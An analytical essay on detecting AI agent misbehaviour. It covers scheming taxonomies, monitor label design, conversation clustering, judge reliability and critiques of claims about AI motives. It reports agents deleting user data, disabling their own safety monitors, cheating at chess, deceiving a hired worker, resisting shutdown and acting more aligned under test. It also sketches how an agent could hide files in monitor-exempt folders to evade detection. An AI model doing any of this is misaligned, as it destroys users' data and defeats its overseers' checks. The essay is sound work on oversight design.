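Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for misbehaviour in more than 183,000 transcripts of AI sessions that people had posted on X. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developers or users intend. Their label set has ten behaviours, all of which experimenters had already reported:

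| Group | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Misaligned only ("scheming-related") | A single action against the user's intentions or company policy; several steps towards such an objective; seeking excessive or prohibited resources; protecting its own goals from change |
| Covert only ("scheming-related") | Showing an understanding of its situation, such as being in a test; making unexpected copies of itself; writing out reasoning that differs from its real reasoning |
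| Both ("scheming") | Appearing more aligned than it is; concealing its capabilities; misleading someone in pursuit of a misaligned goal |

The researchers scored reports on a nine-point scale and counted those with at least five points. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents, or about 0.4% of the transcripts.

The list has no entry for a mistake or a misunderstood instruction. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because the request was ambiguous has acted against the user's intentions, so it fits the list's first description. Shaffer Shane and colleagues carefully call such behaviour "scheming-related", but a headline writer can easily shorten this to "scheming".

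The search for posts combined words about AI with words about scheming, so it was unlikely to find behaviour that nobody had described in those terms. Many of the screenshots came with the poster's explanation of what the agent had done wrong, which could influence anyone who judged them.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so more discussion doesn't explain the whole increase. But the number of posts doesn't show how many more people were running agents by March, so the average agent may not have been behaving any worse.

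### An agent that deletes files

A list of agent misbehaviours should include destroying data. In July 2026, an automated monitor that sorts AI news into "incidents" and "hazards" labelled one such case an incident. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that the model deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent.

In an invented example, a company's monitor has four labels: "destruction of data", "unauthorised access", "concealment" and "none". An engineer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent fixes it and then deletes 412 files from a folder called "scratch", because the project's standing instructions require it to delete old temporary files after every job. The monitor doesn't receive those instructions. Its list defines destruction of data as permanently deleting files that the user didn't ask the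 agent to delete, so it returns that label with a score of 8 out of 10, above the threshold of 6.

Unlike a forest map with no class for fallow, this list has a suitable label, "none". But the event also meets the definition of "destruction of data", as clearing a fallow again meets the definition of "tree cover loss".

A reviewer can first check the detection by comparing the log with the disk. If the 412 files are gone, the monitor was right about what happened, and a more capable monitor given the same log and definition could reasonably give the same label.

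The company can then add the standing instructions and the logs of the last 30 jobs as context. Under the instructions, the agent must delete anything in the scratch folder more than seven days old, and all 30 jobs ended with the same kind of clean-up. This establishes that the agent did what the project required, but not that the 412 files were disposable.

To avoid repeating this inquiry after every job, the company could add a "scheduled clean-up" category and treat it as harmless. Suppose it runs 20,000 jobs a week, of which 2,000 include a harmless clean-up and 20 delete something that somebody needed. Half of the harmful deletions happen in scratch folders. With the original categories, the monitor flags 90% of both the harmless clean-ups and the harmful deletions. With the revised categories, it ignores deletions in scratch folders but still flags 2% of the harmless clean-ups by mistake.

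| Weekly result | Original list | With "scheduled clean-up" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless clean-ups flagged | 1,800 | 40 |
| Harmful deletions flagged | 18 | 9 |
| Harmful deletions missed | 2 | 11 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1% | 18% |

Reviewers now have 49 flags to read instead of 1,818, and a far larger share of them are worth reading. But the monitor misses over five times as many harmful deletions, because ten of them now have a harmless label. Old forest cleared under the label "shifting cultivation" can escape notice in the same way. The company could check a random 100 of the roughly 1,970 exempted jobs each week. That would give it about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten harmful deletions in one week, and an 87% chance over four weeks.

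Finally, the project's own engineers, who are the local experts, read the names of the 412 files. They recognise three as a colleague's only copy of a week's measurements, saved in the scratch folder because another disk was full. No one could have learned this from the log. The agent followed its instructions, and the instructions caused a loss. Reviewers could not record that finding on a form that offered only "misconduct" and "false alarm".

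The engineers can correct their own instructions, but they don't know whether other teams keep valuable files in scratch folders. Whoever wrote the instructions also has a reason to call the loss minor.

### Grouping logs without a preset list

The company in the example first has to notice that clean-ups account for most of its flags. It could do this by grouping the logs by content, without choosing the groups in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic built to group conversations with its model, Claude, in this way.

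Clio first has a language model summarise some aspect of each conversation, such as the task that the user requested. It converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a set number of groups. It starts with a provisional centre for each group, assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the process. Each round reduces this total, until it stops falling:

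total = sum over all conversations of (distance to the centre of its group)²

A language model then reads samples from each group and writes a title and description. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic used the groups of conversations to find errors in its existing safety classifiers. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was on a scale from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the groups where they disagreed were the most useful for finding errors.

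The classifiers flagged many conversations in several groups that gave little cause for concern, including advice on résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of creatures in the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that résumés set off the classifiers because they contain so much personal information, which is also common in attempts to track or target someone. The comparison also showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a group of unrestricted role-playing conversations on sensitive themes.

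The team treated the model's ratings as correct for this comparison. If the rating model and the classifiers made the same mistake, their scores would agree and the group would go unnoticed, much as two forest maps can agree because both lack the same category.

The 94% is also little evidence of how well Clio handles unfamiliar behaviour, because the researchers had built the categories into the test data themselves. K-means puts every conversation into the nearest group, however distant, so a rare practice can disappear into a larger group. The practice then has no category of its own, even though nobody wrote a fixed list of categories. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can group outliers badly and is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

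Protecting users' privacy makes rare behaviour even harder to find. For general research, Clio discards small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a small group. In a run of 100,000 conversations, a minimum of 50 would hide any practice that occurred in fewer than one in 2,000. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum and restricts who can see the results.

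Agents add another difficulty because a job can include many actions that the user never requested. Clio's summary of the task in the invented example would be something like "fix a failing test". It would omit the 412 deleted files, so the grouping could not take them into account. An analyst could ask for a summary of what each agent deleted, but would first have to suspect that deletions were the problem.

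### When the user notices first

OpenAI has tried starting from users' reactions instead. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Sheahan describes AI judges that search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood is getting worse. The judges then check whether the model could have caused this, and group the problems they find.

In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether to remove certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that removed whole rows, and the user lost all the data. According to Sheahan, the mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint, because whether the macro was wrong depended on what the user had meant.

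Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's written rules for its models, so checking only those conversations gives a modest advantage. If moods worsen in a tenth of all conversations, and the violation rate there is exactly double the rate elsewhere, those conversations contain only 18% of all violations (0.2 / 1.1). The method would miss the other 82%. It also has few user reactions to examine when an agent runs overnight with no user present.

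Sheahan compared three generations of judges with human experts, who had rated how serious each problem was. The newest judge's ratings were closest to the experts', and it had the best F1 score. But the test set was deliberately built with more misbehaviour than ordinary traffic contains, so a judge's flags would be less reliable in use than they were in the test. As with the importer's screen, a larger share of flags are wrong when real problems are rarer.

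Judges and staff can also disagree about which list a case belongs on. One judge flagged ChatGPT for polishing a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. OpenAI considered this misuse by a person, rather than misbehaviour by the model, if the user meant to deceive someone. The distinction may be fair, but a team that counted only model misbehaviour would leave the case out.

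High agreement between judges and people can also be misleading, because both can easily give the same answer to a question that has no correct answer. DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios for testing whether models deceive, reports 97.1% agreement with human reviewers, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide what was true.

### Behaviour that fits no category

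OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, a model trained for long jobs failed in new ways that the company's tests hadn't covered, and the company paused access. It then wrote new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Like a plot's image history, the whole sequence can help a monitor judge a single step, which may look harmless but be part of a harmful series, or the reverse.

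Other behaviour goes unreported because it fits no official definition of harm. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had been posting to a German software developers' wiki. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade; SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number of posts by the agents at roughly 17,000. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

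An EU code requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A forest map that has no category for a practice still records it under another one, but a reporting rule can leave an episode like this unrecorded.

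Later that month OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. That phrase is also an "other" category, but a better one than "culturable waste" because people are more likely to ask what happened. The framework is voluntary, though, so OpenAI still decides which behaviour belongs in that category.

### Monitors that read a supplied policy

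Once a developer knows what is missing from a list, it has to update the monitor. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, reads a policy that the developer supplies at the time of use, much as newer moderation systems do. The company in the invented example could exempt clean-ups by adding a sentence to its policy, but the result would depend heavily on how that sentence was worded.

| What the agent deletes | "Ignore routine clean-up" | "Ignore files over seven days old in folders named in the instructions" | The same, "if the project can recreate them" |
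|---|---|---|---|
| Old temporary files in the scratch folder | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Yesterday's files in the scratch folder | Probably ignored | Flagged | Flagged |
| Old measurements in the scratch folder, with no other copy | Probably ignored | Ignored | Flagged, if the monitor can tell |
| A user's documents, which the agent's log describes as "tidying up" | Possibly ignored | Flagged | Flagged |

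The shortest version depends on how the monitor interprets "routine", which an agent's description of its own work could influence. The longest version is the safest, but it depends on whether a file has another copy, and the log may not show that. If the monitor can't tell, the policy should require it to pass the case to a person. Even then, the monitor may choose a label, since language models tend to avoid "none of the above" when another answer looks plausible.

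In Chance and Chang's tests on reclaimed slurs, adding definitions to the prompt improved some moderation systems and made others worse. Those systems judged short posts, and an agent's log can be far longer and harder to interpret.

Small changes in wording can also affect the result. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges answer the same question differently depending on whether it is phrased positively or negatively, and note that many studies of misaligned models use prompts with leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful". A company that rewrites its policy could therefore see its count of violations jump even though its agents haven't changed, just as forest statistics can jump when mapmakers revise their method.

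The company can use saved logs to run the old and new policies on the same few hundred jobs, including some that the project's engineers have already reviewed, and see which labels change. If it keeps the older logs, it can rescore those too and avoid a break in the record.

### Reading motives into behaviour

A label such as "destruction of data" describes an action, while "scheming" also describes a motive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that researchers have been too quick to claim that AI systems have such motives. It compares studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

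Those attempts seemed very successful at first. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. The trainers had noted the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance.

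Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including a reliance on striking stories. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker to solve a test meant to block bots, and telling the worker it was a blind person. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and operated the browser.

They also criticise definitions that count ordinary errors as misconduct. In a study of chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the positions of the pieces in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly.

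Many experiments give a model conflicting goals, such as finishing a set of problems and shutting itself down. If the model sometimes keeps working, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a harmless case, in which someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and then tells it that another is better. If the model wavered between the desserts, the result would be formally the same, but nobody would consider it a threat to humanity.

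A later investigation of one shutdown experiment supports their point. According to Gupta and colleagues, it traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. They also tested probes, small classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's internal numbers. The probes often raised false alarms over sarcasm and translations of somebody else's lies, which contained false statements even though the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

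One reply is that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly, so the failure of the ape studies doesn't show that scheming will never appear. Summerfield and colleagues accept this and say they are not trying to dismiss the risk.

A reply that is harder to answer is that the possible harm is great enough to justify acting on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence. Gupta and colleagues offer a better answer by separating the decision about whether to act from the decision about what to conclude. Evidence that a model behaved in a certain way can justify monitoring it or reporting the behaviour, but researchers should not describe its motive as established. Similarly, a platform can have good reason to look at a suspicious photograph without having grounds to accuse the parent who took it.

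Shaffer Shane and colleagues answer the complaint that experiments are contrived with incidents from ordinary use, which show that agents also disregard instructions and get around safeguards outside the laboratory. These incidents are weaker evidence than experiments about agents' motives, because people post the screenshots they find striking, and there is no comparison case in which the instructions were clearer.

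Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) makes an argument that avoids much of the criticism from Summerfield and colleagues, though it doesn't mention them. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI developers, points out that training rewards behaviour that looks good to whatever is checking it. If an action helps with the task but breaks a rule, and the checker misses the violation, training reinforces the action. Over time this favours misbehaviour that is hard to detect. The argument doesn't depend on any claim about a model's intentions, just as camouflage can be explained without assuming that moths intend to deceive birds. It predicts a danger but doesn't show how common it is, and Apollo Research says that researchers don't agree on how likely advanced systems are to scheme.

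Monitors can avoid some of this dispute by using labels that describe actions. A reviewer can check whether an agent "deleted files outside the named folders", but needs a theory of why the agent did it to call the deletion "sabotage". Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest defining deception by its effect, for instance as output that makes an evaluator less accurate. A developer still needs to investigate motives, or their equivalent in software, because the cause of a deletion affects whether it will happen again.

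### Where the comparison with forest maps is weak

Developers can investigate why an agent did something by running it again. In the invented example, they could give the agent the same job in a copy of the project with the clean-up instruction removed. If the agent stops deleting files, the instruction was probably the cause. Mapmakers can't run this kind of test, because they can't repeat a hillside's last twelve years with a different farming rule.

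A single rerun proves little, because the same agent can act differently each time. Developers would need about 3,000 reruns to be likely to see a one-in-a-thousand mistake again, the same number of checks an audit would need to find an equally rare misfit.

An agent may also behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a fallow looks the same whether or not a satellite is overhead. Apollo Research reports that models often act more aligned when they think they are in a test, so an agent may behave well in reruns only because the copied project looked artificial. Logs from ordinary work are therefore valuable evidence, even though developers can't control the conditions of that work.

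Logs are also much fuller than satellite records, because they can list every command in order, without clouds or weeks between observations. But the decisive fact may be outside the log, as the standing instructions were in the invented example. Unlike a farmer watched by satellite, an agent can also interfere with the record. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring.

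Asking an agent why it did something is less informative than asking a farmer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may leave out what influenced the answer. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave models a hint and the models changed their answers to match. The models' written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30% of cases. (Elsewhere, the paper says that models *failed* to mention it 20 to 30% of the time, which would be much less worrying.) CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to leave out or hide parts of their reasoning.

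An explanation can still suggest a test. If an agent's reasoning refers to the standing instructions, developers can remove those instructions and see whether the deletions stop.

Treating a broad category of activity as harmless is riskier when monitoring agents than when monitoring land. Farmers may change when they clear a fallow to suit a rule, but training could adapt an agent to a monitor's exemptions much more directly. Suppose a developer rewards agents for finishing jobs quickly and penalises them when a monitor flags their work, but the monitor ignores scratch folders. An agent that moves an inconvenient file there and lets the next clean-up delete it gets the reward and avoids the penalty, so training would reinforce the behaviour that the exemption hides. The developer can reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of exempted jobs and by not training agents on the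 monitor's flags.
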